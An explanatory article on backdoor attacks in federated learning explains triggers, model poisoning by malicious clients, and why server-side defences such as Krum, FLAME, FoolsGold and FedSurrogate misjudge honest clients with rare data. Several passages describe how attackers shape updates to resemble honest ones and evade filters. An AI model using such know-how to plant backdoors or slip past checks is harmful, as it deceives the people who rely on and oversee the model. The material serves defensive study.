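# Why server-only defences against backdoors in federated learning struggle

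## What does the server see in federated learning, and what is it asked to detect?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate holders, known as clients. These may be phones, hospitals, companies or vehicles. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method under this name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo collections in mind. Text typed on phones is useful for training a model to predict the next word, but it includes passwords, and few users would want a copy of it stored in a data centre.

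Federated learning protects privacy by keeping clients' training data from the server. This also means the server cannot directly check whether a client has trained on something harmful, which makes backdoors hard to detect.

### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks some clients, usually at random, and sends each of them the current weights of the global model, that is, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Each client trains from that starting point, typically making a few passes over its own data. It then subtracts the weights it received from the weights it ended up with and returns the difference. This difference is the client's update. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the old global model and begins the next round with the result. With w(t) for the global model in round t, m for the number of clients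 in the round and Δ for an update, the rule is

w(t+1) = w(t) + (1/m) × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ)

Suppose a model has only two weights, currently (2.0, 1.0), and three clients train it. They finish at (2.3, 0.9), (2.1, 1.2) and (1.9, 1.2), so their updates are (+0.3, −0.1), (+0.1, +0.2) and (−0.1, +0.2). The average update is (+0.1, +0.1), which makes the new global model (2.1, 1.1). All three clients are honest, but the first and third move the first weight in opposite directions because their data differ in kind. Researchers call such data heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed).

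Some papers write the formula with a minus sign. *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Molina-Coronado, 2024) defines the update as above, local weights minus global weights, but then subtracts the average. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, uses the same sign. Taken literally, this would move the example to (1.9, 0.9), and every round would undo what the clients had learned. The minus sign is a notation error, probably left over from the version of the method in which clients send gradients. A gradient points in the direction in which the model's error grows, so the server has to subtract it, as McMahan and colleagues do.

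Their original rule also gives more weight to clients with more data. Dao and colleagues use equal weights instead, because a malicious client could overstate the size of its dataset, and the server cannot count examples it never sees. If the third client in the example claimed eight examples and the other two reported one each, the global model would move to (1.96, 1.17), most of the way to where the third client alone would have put it.

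In the image experiments in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), the model had 2.7 million weights, and the server received updates from 10 of 100 clients in each round. The server's only evidence of what a client did in a round was therefore a list of 2.7 million numbers, one for each weight.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model give an attacker's chosen output when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, and work normally otherwise. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an early example, a classifier for American street signs that misread a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. The classifier did as well on the user's validation images as the best honestly trained networks. The attacker was an outside contractor to whom the user had outsourced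 all the training.

In federated learning, the attacker controls one or a few clients and has to get the backdoor into the global model through their updates. Averaging gives some protection. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that when a malicious client trained on bad data but otherwise behaved normally, the other clients' contributions cancelled most of the effect, and the rest soon faded from the global model. But an attacker who controls a client's device can also alter the update directly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies this as model poisoning, as distinct from poisoning the training data. In a next-word prediction task with about 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed to compromise only 8 to reach 50% success on the backdoor. Poisoning the data alone took at least 50 times as many.

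The server in this task picked 100 participants per round, so with 8 attackers among 80,000 it would select an attacker in about one round out of a hundred. A filter that wrongly rejected 1% of honest clients (its false positive rate) would reject an average of one per round, though nearly all rounds would contain no attacker.

Triggers are broadly either artificial or semantic. An artificial trigger is a mark that the attacker adds to the input, such as a small pattern of pixels in the corner of an image, and the attacker has to add it each time to activate the backdoor. A semantic trigger is a natural feature of the input, so an ordinary user can activate the backdoor with an input that nobody has altered. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and made the global model label certain cars as birds: green cars in one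 experiment, cars with racing stripes in another, and cars in front of a vertically striped wall in a third. For the word predictor, the trigger was the opening of a sentence, which the model then completed with the attacker's word.

Some cases fall between the two. The attacker must physically put the sticker on the stop sign, but no one edits the digital image. NIST also cites work on face recognition that uses sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

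The distinction matters because many defences look for a fixed pattern. NIST warns that semantic triggers would be difficult for methods that try to reconstruct the trigger or inspect the finished model. *Color Matters* (2026) reports that most defences for federated learning have still been tested against only a narrow range of fixed triggers. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, only the attacker held images with the trigger feature. When honest clients have similar images with correct labels, their training counteracts the semantic backdoor, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that the global model then forgets it faster.

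### How researchers measure an attack

Two numbers recur in this literature. Attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of trigger inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. An attacker wants a high attack success rate, while a defender wants it near zero. Both want main-task accuracy to stay where it was, the defender because a defence that ruins the model is useless.

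In one of Molina-Coronado's undefended test runs, a model was trained to recognise handwritten digits while 40% of the clients were malicious, a far larger share than most studies assume. Without an attack, the model classified 97.3% of ordinary digits correctly. Under attack, it still classified 96.9% correctly, but it also assigned 98.6% of the digits carrying the trigger to the attacker's class. A server that monitored only the model's accuracy would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

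Attack success rate can be above zero even when a model has no backdoor. In a task with ten equally common classes, such a model may put about 10% of trigger images in the attacker's class by chance. The rate can be much higher when attackers have optimised the trigger against the global model. Dao and colleagues measured rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning had begun, because the optimised trigger already resembled features of the target class. Papers also differ in when they measure the rate. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for even a single round, while Dao and colleagues average over the last 30 rounds of the attack and separately record how long the backdoor lasts after the attack ends.

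Only someone who knows the trigger can compute the attack success rate. Researchers can compute it because they planted the trigger, but a server in actual operation doesn't know the trigger, so it cannot directly measure the rate that would show whether the global model has a backdoor.

### Who can see and change what

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, classifies the parties by what they can inspect and what they can tamper with. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) gives similar lists for attackers who control a client and attackers who control the server. The table combines these with the threat model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, and assumes the usual case, in which the server is trustworthy.

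| Party | Can see | Cannot see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | The global model in every round; each client's update, unless secure aggregation hides it | Any client's data; how a client produced its update | Which clients take part; the rule for combining updates; the global model |
| Honest client | The global model in the rounds it joins; its own data and update | Other clients' data and updates | Its own update, by training as instructed |
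| Malicious client | The global model in the rounds it joins; its own data and update; the trigger; whatever its accomplices share | Honest clients' data and updates | Its data, its training procedure, the update it sends, and all of these again in the next round |

Researchers disagree about whether the attacker knows which defence the server runs, an assumption the table leaves out. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume the attacker does, following the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the aggregation rule. A defence that passes under the second assumption may still fail against an adaptive attacker, one who adjusts to the defence in use.

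A malicious client in federated learning receives the global model's full weights, because it could not train without them. It can run the model on its own machine on as many inputs as it likes, and the server sees none of this activity. *Advances and Open Problems* states that black-box access, where the attacker cannot inspect the weights, is generally not the situation in federated learning. Accounts of these attacks sometimes describe the client as "querying" the global model, but that word fits a setting where the model sits behind an online service and an outsider can only send inputs and read the answers. As NIST explains, attackers in that setting try to keep the number of queries down, which a federated client has no need to do.

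A malicious client may not have an up-to-date copy of the model. If the server draws a few thousand phones per round from hundreds of millions, the same phone will seldom take part twice, and its copy soon goes out of date. *Advances and Open Problems* calls this "stale whitebox" access. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes a grey box, which it treats as the most general case. In a federation of a dozen hospitals, most clients join every round, so a malicious one always has the current model. An attacker who controls many phones can have it nearly as often.

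### Where a defence can sit

A defence can act in four places, three of them on the server. Before aggregation, the server can examine the updates and discard those that look suspicious. During aggregation, it can replace the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates (robust aggregation). After aggregation, it can try to clean the new global model, for instance by limiting the size of the weights and adding a little noise. The fourth place is on the clients, which can change how they train or check the model against their own data. *FAROS* (2026) uses the same three stages for the server, and Dao and colleagues add the clients.

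The three-client example shows how robust aggregation works and how it can discard honest changes. The trimmed mean, one of the simplest robust aggregation rules, takes each weight separately, drops the highest and lowest proposed changes and averages the rest. For the first weight that leaves +0.1, as before. For the second it leaves +0.2, so the new global model is (2.1, 1.2) instead of (2.1, 1.1). The rule has removed the first client's −0.1, which was honest but in the minority.

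Defences applied at different stages suit different attacks. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports that outlier detection and robust aggregation work against malicious updates that deviate strongly from the rest, while methods that remove a backdoor from the finished model work against those that deviate only slightly. If so, a server would want both. Research effort has still been lopsided. Of the 17 defences in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, 9 are robust aggregation rules, 6 detect anomalous updates, 1 treats the global model after aggregation and 1 runs on the clients. They chose methods with open-source code, so the benchmark doesn't cover the whole field, but 16 of its 17 defences run on the server, which fits the common remark that most defences do.

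### The claim against server-only defences

Molina-Coronado made that remark in December 2024 and followed it with two objections. The first is that "the server cannot access the training data to confirm attacks". Molina-Coronado grants that updates are useful for spotting irregularities, so the objection is about confirming that an irregularity is an attack. In the example above, a server might well notice that only the first client pushed the second weight down, but it could not look at that client's data to find out why.

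The other objection is that the server gives attackers information they can use to evade its defences. These defences mostly act during aggregation in each round, after which the server sends the aggregated model back to the clients, including malicious ones. Attackers can analyse that model and shape their next updates to resemble honest ones. Perfect test data wouldn't solve this problem, because the server would still have to send clients the global model for training to continue.

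Both objections appear in the paper's introduction, where they motivate a defence that runs on the clients. The experiments compare that defence with five others on two small image datasets, but they do not test either limit on its own, so the evidence for the two-part claim has to come from elsewhere.

As early as 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues wrote that the server "by design has no visibility into how these updates are generated". They argued that defences against poisoned data need the data, that anomaly detection needs the individual updates, and that a server that respects its clients' privacy should have neither. They had in mind systems with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Molina-Coronado assumes the server can see each update, but still finds that it has too little evidence.

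The 2018 wording also covers more than data. A client with clean data could still send an update that was not computed from it, so inspecting the data would not be enough unless the server could also check the training. *Advances and Open Problems* discusses ways to do this, including zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a client show that it followed the protocol without revealing its data. In 2019, it described using these proofs efficiently in federated learning as an open problem. Such a proof would establish that the client ran the agreed training procedure, but the server would still have to inspect the data to find out whether the client had labelled its green cars as birds beforehand.

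## Why can the server not confirm an attack from the updates alone?

An unusual update may come from a client that trained on poisoned data, or from an honest client whose data are rare. Both kinds of update can change the model's weights in much the same way, so the server often cannot tell from the update which kind of client sent it.

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) describes a small experiment in which ten honest clients, each holding images of a different digit, trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. Two malicious clients then joined, holding images of 1s labelled as 7s. The final model classified 96.2% of 1s as 7s, while its accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. This attack mislabels a whole class and needs no trigger, but a backdoor presents the server with the same problem. Two of the three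 clients that trained on 1s were malicious, so a server that followed the majority would have favoured their updates, even though anyone who could see the images would have spotted the wrong labels immediately.

Differences between clients' data also help attackers hide, as Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. Detection is harder still because clients usually train on small random batches of their data, so even an honest client with unchanged data sends a somewhat different update each time.

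Even if the server could see the clients' data, it could not always confirm an attack. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) tested attackers who copied one honest client's updates. No filter can separate the copies from the original, and they do harm by giving one client's data the weight of several. When 5 of 25 clients did this on very heterogeneous digit data, the robust aggregation rule Krum, explained below, reached 37% accuracy, against 93% for plain averaging. This attack degrades the whole model and does not plant a backdoor. With most backdoors, the data would reveal the attacker because it contains mislabelled examples, such as a car labelled as a bird.

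### What the tests measure

The server cannot inspect clients' data, so its defences mostly compare clients with one another. In a simplified example, seven clients train a model with a single weight. Five honest clients with ordinary data send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. A sixth is also honest but has rare data, and sends 3.0. The seventh is malicious and sends 1.05, which represents a backdoored update that is close to the others overall. This can happen because a real update has millions of entries, and a backdoor can sit in some of them without moving the whole update far from the rest.

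Norm clipping looks only at size. The norm, or length, of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server sets a limit τ and shrinks any update that is longer:

Δ → Δ × min(1, τ / ‖Δ‖)

Clipping shortens any update that exceeds a length limit and keeps its direction. With a limit of 2, an update of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (1.2, 1.6). This caps one client's influence in a round, which is useful against attackers who multiply their update to outweigh everybody else's, but it does not identify attackers. Among the seven clients, a limit of 1.2 would cut the rare-data client from 3.0 to 1.2 and leave the attacker's 1.05 unchanged. Fung and colleagues point out that length also depends on innocent factors, such as the learning rate a client uses.

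In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) show that a single malicious client can push a plain or weighted average to any value it likes. The server could give that client a weight of zero, but they note that it would first have to know which client to silence. They introduce Krum, which picks the single update closest to its neighbours instead of averaging. Krum ignores distant updates because two attackers could otherwise cooperate, with one dragging the centre of the group towards the other.

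If there are n clients and the server assumes that f of them are malicious, a client's score is the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest updates. The lowest score wins. With seven clients and one assumed attacker, each client is scored against four neighbours. The attacker's nearest neighbours are 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, each 0.05 away, and then 0.9 or 1.2, each 0.15 away:

3 × 0.05² + 0.15² = 0.03

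The rare-data client's four nearest neighbours are 1.2, 1.1, 1.05 and 1.0:

1.8² + 1.9² + 1.95² + 2.0² ≈ 14.65

| Client | Update | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.0225 |
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.0225 |
| Malicious | 1.05 | 0.03 |
| Honest | 1.1 | 0.0325 |
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.0825 |
| Honest | 1.2 | 0.1125 |
| Honest, rare data | 3.0 | 14.65 |

Krum would choose one of the clients at 1.0, so it would not select the attacker this round. But the attacker ranks third of seven, ahead of three ordinary honest clients, and the client with rare data ranks last by a factor of more than a hundred.

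Multi-Krum, a common variant, averages several of the updates with the lowest scores. If it keeps six of the seven, it drops the rare-data client and keeps the attacker, and the result is 1.04. The average of the six honest clients is 1.37, and a plain average of all seven is 1.32. In this case, the filtered result is off by 0.33, while the unfiltered average is off by only 0.05.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum works if the number of clients exceeds 2f + 2, the random variation in honest updates is small enough, and the honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution. Under the last condition, honest clients differ only by chance, so a 3.0 among values near 1 is suspicious. That condition fails when clients have heterogeneous data.

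Theoretical guarantees for Multi-Krum came later. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gave one for a slightly adapted version. In *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues gave what they call the first proof for Multi-Krum itself, with bounds never worse than Krum's. These results limit how far the output can lie from the honest average, but the server cannot use them to identify malicious clients.

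A third family of tests compares the directions of updates, usually by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Honest updates can have low similarity to each other. The three honest clients in the earlier two-weight example sent (+0.3, −0.1), (+0.1, +0.2) and (−0.1, +0.2). The second and third updates have a similarity of 0.6, but the first and third have a similarity of −0.71, which is an angle of 135 degrees.

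FLAME, a defence from 2022, groups clients by the direction of their updates, clustering those that lie close together and leaving isolated ones out. It treats the largest group as honest and discards the rest, which makes sense only if most clients are honest. It then clips the remaining updates and adds random noise to weaken any backdoor that is left. A rule that kept the majority group would keep the second and third of those three honest clients and drop the first.

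Fung and colleagues proposed FoolsGold, a defence that treats updates as suspicious when they are too similar, rather than too different. One attacker may run many clients, known as sybils, and since these share a goal, their updates should resemble one another more than honest updates do. The server therefore keeps a running history of each client's updates, compares the histories in pairs by cosine similarity, and gives less weight to clients that look too much alike. Unlike Krum, FoolsGold does not need an estimate of the number of attackers. An honest client may resemble a sybil by accident, so FoolsGold also has a pardoning step to reduce false positives. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) explains that FoolsGold then rescales the scores so that the highest is 1, assuming that at least one client is honest.

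This test does little against a lone attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble, and it can mistake honest clients with similar data for accomplices. FoolsGold treats agreement between clients as a sign of collusion, which would be correct for the two clients with mislabelled 1s. FLAME treats it as a sign of honesty, which would be correct for a thousand phones whose owners type in the same language. The right interpretation depends on who the clients are, and the similarity score doesn't show that.

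### What happens to honest clients with rare data

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) tested this on images in *Attack of the Tails*. They collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not appear in the CIFAR-10 image collection, and divided them between an attacker and ten honest clients out of 200. The attacker labelled its planes "truck", while the honest clients correctly labelled theirs "airplane".

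During training, Krum never selected an update from any client that held these planes, honest or malicious. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several honest clients with these planes took part in the same round, so that their updates had each other as neighbours. Both rules kept the attacker out by rejecting updates from clients that held these planes, including honest ones.

In a second experiment they measured what this did to the model. They split CIFAR-10 evenly at random among 90 clients, so that differences between the clients' data would not affect the result, and gave one honest client 588 extra pictures of WOW Airlines planes with correct labels. Krum blocked the attacker but also rejected the client with the extra planes for being too different, and the global model classified those planes poorly. Without a defence, the model performed better for that client but acquired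 the backdoor. They also tried adding noise to the global model as a defence, which weakened the backdoor but lowered accuracy generally, and more on Southwest planes than on ordinary ones.

These experiments date from 2020 and cover a few older defences. Wang and colleagues also proved that finding a backdoor in a finished model is computationally hard in the worst case, though that result concerns the global model more than the updates.

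A defence can keep a model from learning rare data even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained digit classifiers with no malicious clients, on data in which some digits were far more common than others and different clients held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while Krum reached 89.9% and two rules based on medians reached 80.4% and 82.6%. They report that scores in that range correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits. Their toy example shows the cause. If about half the clients hold the value +1 and the rest hold −1, the true average is about 0, but Krum and the medians will return +1 or −1 because no client holds a value near 0.

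One robust rule, centred clipping, lost nothing in the same experiment and also reached 98.8%. It limits how far each update can pull the result away from a running estimate of the average. A server can therefore limit influence without throwing rare data away if it sets the clipping limit sensibly, but clipping does not identify which clients are malicious.

Their own remedy, bucketing, partly repairs the other rules. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies Krum or a median to the group averages, which differ less than individual updates do. With groups of two, the weaker median rule rose from 80.4% to 95.6% and Krum from 89.9% to 93.3%. However, one malicious update contaminates its whole group, so with groups of two the share of malicious inputs can double. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) objects that bucketing makes the inputs more alike only on average over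 many shuffles. In some rounds the shuffle will not help, and attackers can do the most damage in those rounds.

### A lower bound on the error

Karimireddy and colleagues also formalised the server's dilemma as a theorem. Suppose that a share δ of the clients may be malicious, and that the honest clients' gradients have an average squared distance from their mean of at most ζ². For any training algorithm, there are cases in which the squared gradient at the final model is at least of order δζ². A gradient of zero would mean that the model had reached the optimum, so the theorem limits how close to the optimum the server can be sure of getting. This bound grows with both the share of attackers and the spread of honest gradients, and it is zero if either of them is zero.

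The proof sets up two situations that look identical to the server. In a small version of it, ten clients train a model with one weight, x. Each client's error is half the squared distance between x and the value that best fits its data. Nine clients report a best value of 0, and the tenth reports 10.

If the tenth client is honest but unusual, the server should serve all ten clients, and the best shared value is the average, x = 1. If the tenth client is malicious and has invented its report, the server should ignore it and choose x = 0. The server receives the same ten reports in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. Choosing 0 fails an honest client in the first case, and choosing 1 lets an attacker move the model in the second. The safest choice is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 in both cases.

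In the theorem's notation, δ is 0.1 and ζ² is 10 (the actual spread is 9, within the limit). At x = 0.5, the squared gradient is 0.25, which equals δζ²/4. The excess error is 0.125, which equals δζ²/8. The paper has a factor of 1/4 here instead of 1/8, but this slip does not affect how the bound grows.

Longer training doesn't help. In the proof, the server has each client's complete error function, which is far more than it could learn from a list of updates. It still cannot choose, because it has no evidence about whether the tenth client's data are real.

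The theorem concerns optimisation error, which measures how well the model does on average over the honest clients' data. It does not address backdoors specifically, and Karimireddy and colleagues state that they focus on overall accuracy. A model can be optimal for ordinary data and still contain a backdoor, or fall short of the optimum without containing one, so the bound does not prove that servers cannot stop backdoors. The two-situations argument does apply to backdoors, though. If an honest client with rare data could have sent exactly the same update as an attacker, no rule that uses only the updates can treat the two differently.

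The bound can also be avoided if a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once. All the honest gradients then shrink towards zero near the optimum, so honest clients increasingly agree as training goes on, and an attacker who keeps pushing the model elsewhere begins to stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the optimum in this case, provided the honest gradients do not differ too much for the given share of attackers. They think most realistic models are large enough.

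This is a real answer to the bound for accuracy, but it is much less reassuring for backdoors, because a model with enough capacity to fit everyone's honest data may also be able to fit the backdoor. Wang and colleagues expect backdoors to be easier to insert into higher-capacity models.

### How many alarms are false

Even when honest and malicious updates differ on average, a test that separates them fairly well can produce mostly false alarms, because attackers are rare. Suppose a server examines 10,000 updates, of which 1% are malicious. Its detection test catches 95% of the malicious updates and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

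- Of 100 malicious updates, it flags 95.
- Of 9,900 honest updates, it flags 495.

Only 95 of the 590 alarms (16%) are correct, so a flagged client is about five times as likely to be honest as malicious. For 95% of alarms to be correct at the same catch rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.05%, or five flagged updates out of 9,900 honest ones.

This problem tends not to show up in experiments because they use many attackers. With 20% malicious clients, a common setting, the same test would raise 1,900 true alarms and 400 false ones, so 83% of the alarms would be correct. In the word-prediction attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 8 of 80,000 clients were malicious. At that rate, the 10,000 updates would contain one malicious update on average, and the test would raise about 500 false alarms.

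Testing a client over several rounds would help if the test's errors were independent. In the 1% example, a client flagged twice would then have a 78% chance of being malicious. But an honest client with rare data has the same data in the next round, so the test is likely to flag it again. Repeated testing therefore helps clear honest clients that were flagged by chance, but does much less to clear those with unusual data.

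A server could drop suspicious updates without being certain that they are malicious. But dropping 590 of 10,000 updates to remove 95 malicious ones also removes 495 honest ones. That loss would be small if the honest updates were a random sample, but they come disproportionately from clients whose data are unlike everyone else's, and the model cannot get such data from other clients.

### Recent attempts to let honest clients back in

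Newer server-side defences are designed to correct their own false alarms. Ding, Yang and Huang (*FedDLAD*, 2025) name two errors a filter can make: "benign exclusion", when it rejects honest clients, and the "insider threat", when malicious clients remain in the trusted group. Their experiments used 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, and half of the clients took part in each round.

One study tested the first stage of its defence, an outlier detector, on its own. When clients had similar data, the detector held the attack success rate to 0.5% or less on three image datasets. When the data were heterogeneous, it let through attacks that succeeded 77.3% of the time on average. Only the distribution of the data changed between the tests, so the comparison is a fairly direct measure of how much heterogeneity weakens the detector.

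Ding and colleagues found that on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, Krum cut the attack success rate to 2.1% but also reduced main-task accuracy to 45.6%, from 77.8% with no defence. When clients had similar data, accuracy fell much less, from 80.2% to 69.5%.

FedDLAD adds two further stages. One checks the updates weight by weight and reverses the sign of entries far outside the middle half of the values. This brought the average attack success rate on heterogeneous data below 4%. The other, a pardon step, compares each rejected update with the average of the trusted ones and readmits those closest to it in direction. It raised main-task accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average. Readmission also raised the attack success rate on Fashion-MNIST from 1.8% to 3.5%, though the rate fell on the other two datasets.

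The pardon step readmits clients that resemble the trusted group, so it works best for honest clients that the filter should never have suspected. It does little for a client whose data really is different. Among the seven clients on the line, the middle half of the updates runs from 1.0 to 1.15, and by the usual statistical convention anything above about 1.4 is an outlier. The rare-data client's update of 3.0 is above that cutoff, and the sign reversal would turn it into −3.0. The pardon step would then not readmit the client, because its update would point away from the trusted average. In a real update only some entries would flip, so the effect would be milder.

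*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports false positive rates for eight defences, which few papers do. Its experiments used 20 clients with heterogeneous data, 4 of them malicious, and all 20 took part in every round. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results against a standard backdoor triggered by a small red square. Snowball and FedGrad are two other recent detection methods, and Snowball ran here without its warm-up stage.

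| Defence | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients wrongly flagged | Main-task accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3% | 99.8% |
| FoolsGold | 62.0% | 42.1% | 87.3% | 70.4% |
| FLAME | 99.8% | 31.9% | 83.2% | 1.9% |
| FedGrad | 100% | 71.5% | 80.9% | 0.9% |
| Snowball | 100% | 87.6% | 69.9% | 5.0% |
| FedSurrogate | 99.8% | 9.1% | 87.9% | 1.6% |

FLAME stopped the backdoor but rejected about five of the sixteen honest clients. Its false positive rate stayed between 31.4% and 32.0% across four datasets and three attacks. A rule that kept only 11 clients, a bare majority, would reject 5 of the 16 honest clients, or 31%, if all those it kept were honest. The size of the trusted group therefore probably explains this rate better than anything about the rejected clients.

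The results of Abacha and colleagues only partly support their view that heterogeneous data causes these losses. When they gave all clients similar data, FLAME still lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 6.8 with heterogeneous data. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it lowered accuracy by 11.5 points with similar data and 13.0 with heterogeneous data. Some of the loss comes from adding noise and discarding so many clients, whatever data they hold.

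The two papers also report very different results for FLAME. On CIFAR-10, with 20% malicious clients and the same setting for how unevenly the data are spread, Ding and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 78.3%, and Abacha and colleagues measured 1.9%. The experiments differ in the number of clients, the share taking part per round, the network and the details of the poisoning, and neither paper establishes which of these differences matters. A single benchmark result for a filter of this kind is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work in other settings.

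FedSurrogate does better by clustering clients only on the few layers where their updates differ most in direction, since a backdoor tends to concentrate there. It selects these layers again each round. It then scores each client's deeper layers against the average of all clients, accumulates the scores over rounds, and uses them to remove suspects from the trusted group and readmit others. (The paper describes high scores as a sign of honesty, but its algorithm readmits suspects with low scores, so one of the two must be misstated.) It keeps the remaining suspects' updates, but replaces their suspicious layers with those of the most similar trusted client and gives the result less weight.

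Across four datasets and three attacks, the defence wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 9.1% of honest clients, and attack success stayed below 2.1%. The false positive rate rose to 16.4% in one further test, where attackers poisoned only a few layers. The defence also needs honest clients to outnumber malicious ones by some margin. It still worked with 35% malicious clients, but with 45% the attack succeeded 75% of the time.

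These results are good evidence that a server can separate honest from malicious clients much better than Krum or FLAME does, at least on benchmark data with a fixed trigger. But the artificial heterogeneity in these tests is fairly mild, because clients hold different proportions of the same ten or hundred classes and none has anything like the Southwest planes. The tests also use a high share of attackers. If only 1% of 10,000 updates were malicious, FedSurrogate would, at its measured rates, raise about 100 true alarms and between 109 and 901 false ones. Each falsely flagged client would have some of its layers overwritten with another client's.

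## Could the server find the backdoor by examining the model itself?

A backdoor must end up in the global model to do any harm, and the server holds all of that model's weights. A server that also sees individual updates can add each one to the model it sent out and examine that client's version separately. It can run these models on any input without asking clients for data. If it could find a backdoor this way, it would not have to judge clients, as Krum and FLAME do, by how unusual their updates look.

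The weights determine the model's output on every possible input, so in principle they contain all the information about a backdoor. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10^7,398 possible images. The server cannot try them all, and for most of them it has no correct answer to compare with the model's. Wang and colleagues, who ran the experiments with Southwest Airlines planes, also proved three results about how hard this search is.

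### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker changes only the input, and the model itself may have no backdoor. Wang and colleagues' first result links these examples to backdoors. If small alterations would make a model misclassify each of a few rare inputs, then, under a condition explained below, some small change to the weights of one layer makes the model misclassify the same inputs unaltered, while leaving its answers on a given set of ordinary examples exactly as they were.

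A model with two weights shows why. It multiplies the two numbers in an input by the weights (0.9, −0.1), adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. The ordinary input (1, 0) scores 0.9, a yes, and the rare input (0, 1) scores −0.1, a no. Changing the rare input to (0.2, 1) raises its score to 0.08, which turns the output into a yes. An attacker can instead leave the rare input as it is and change the weights to (0.9, 0.08), which also gives it a score of 0.08 while the ordinary input still scores 0.9.

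The theorem also limits how far the weights have to move. If ε is the largest alteration needed, k the number of backdoor inputs and ρ a measure of how distinct the examples look to the layer (the smallest singular value of the matrix of their activations), then

‖change in weights‖ ≤ ε × √k / ρ

In the example ε is 0.2 and both k and ρ are 1, so the limit is 0.2. The actual change was 0.18.

The condition is that the numbers reaching the layer are linearly independent across all the examples, ordinary and rare together. Each example adds one equation that the new weights must satisfy, and independence guarantees that a solution exists. Independence requires the layer to have at least as many inputs as there are examples. Two weights can handle two examples, but the output for a further ordinary input at (0, 2) would go from −0.2 to 0.16, changing its answer too. The last layer of the network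 that Wang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 has 512 inputs, and the dataset has 50,000 training images, so that layer cannot meet the condition for the whole dataset.

Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which remains an unsolved problem. That is fair if the goal is to guarantee that nobody could ever plant a backdoor. But the theorem proves only that weights producing the backdoor exist, not that a malicious client could get them through the averaging step or that a server examining the model would miss them.

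### Checking a model against the right answers

The second result concerns detection. Wang and colleagues consider a defender who has both the model and a function that gives the correct label for every input, and who must decide whether the two ever differ. They prove that this problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A method that always solved it quickly would also quickly solve a large class of problems for which researchers believe no such method exists.

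One of those problems is 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each with three alternatives, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". With 100 variables there are about 10^30 choices.

The proof turns any such list into a network. The network counts the conditions that the input satisfies, subtracts one less than the total number of conditions, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With three conditions, an input that satisfies two of them gives 2 − 2 = 0, and one that satisfies all three gives 3 − 2 = 1. Allowing fractional inputs doesn't change this, because they can be rounded to 0 or 1 in a way that never lowers the output. The correct labelling function is 0 everywhere, so the network differs from it only if the conditions have a solution. Anyone who could always detect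 a difference could therefore solve 3-SAT.

The defender in this proof knows the right answer to every input and still has trouble finding the input that the model gets wrong. Access to clients' data would not remove that difficulty. A real server has a harder task because it has no function that gives the right answers to compare the model with.

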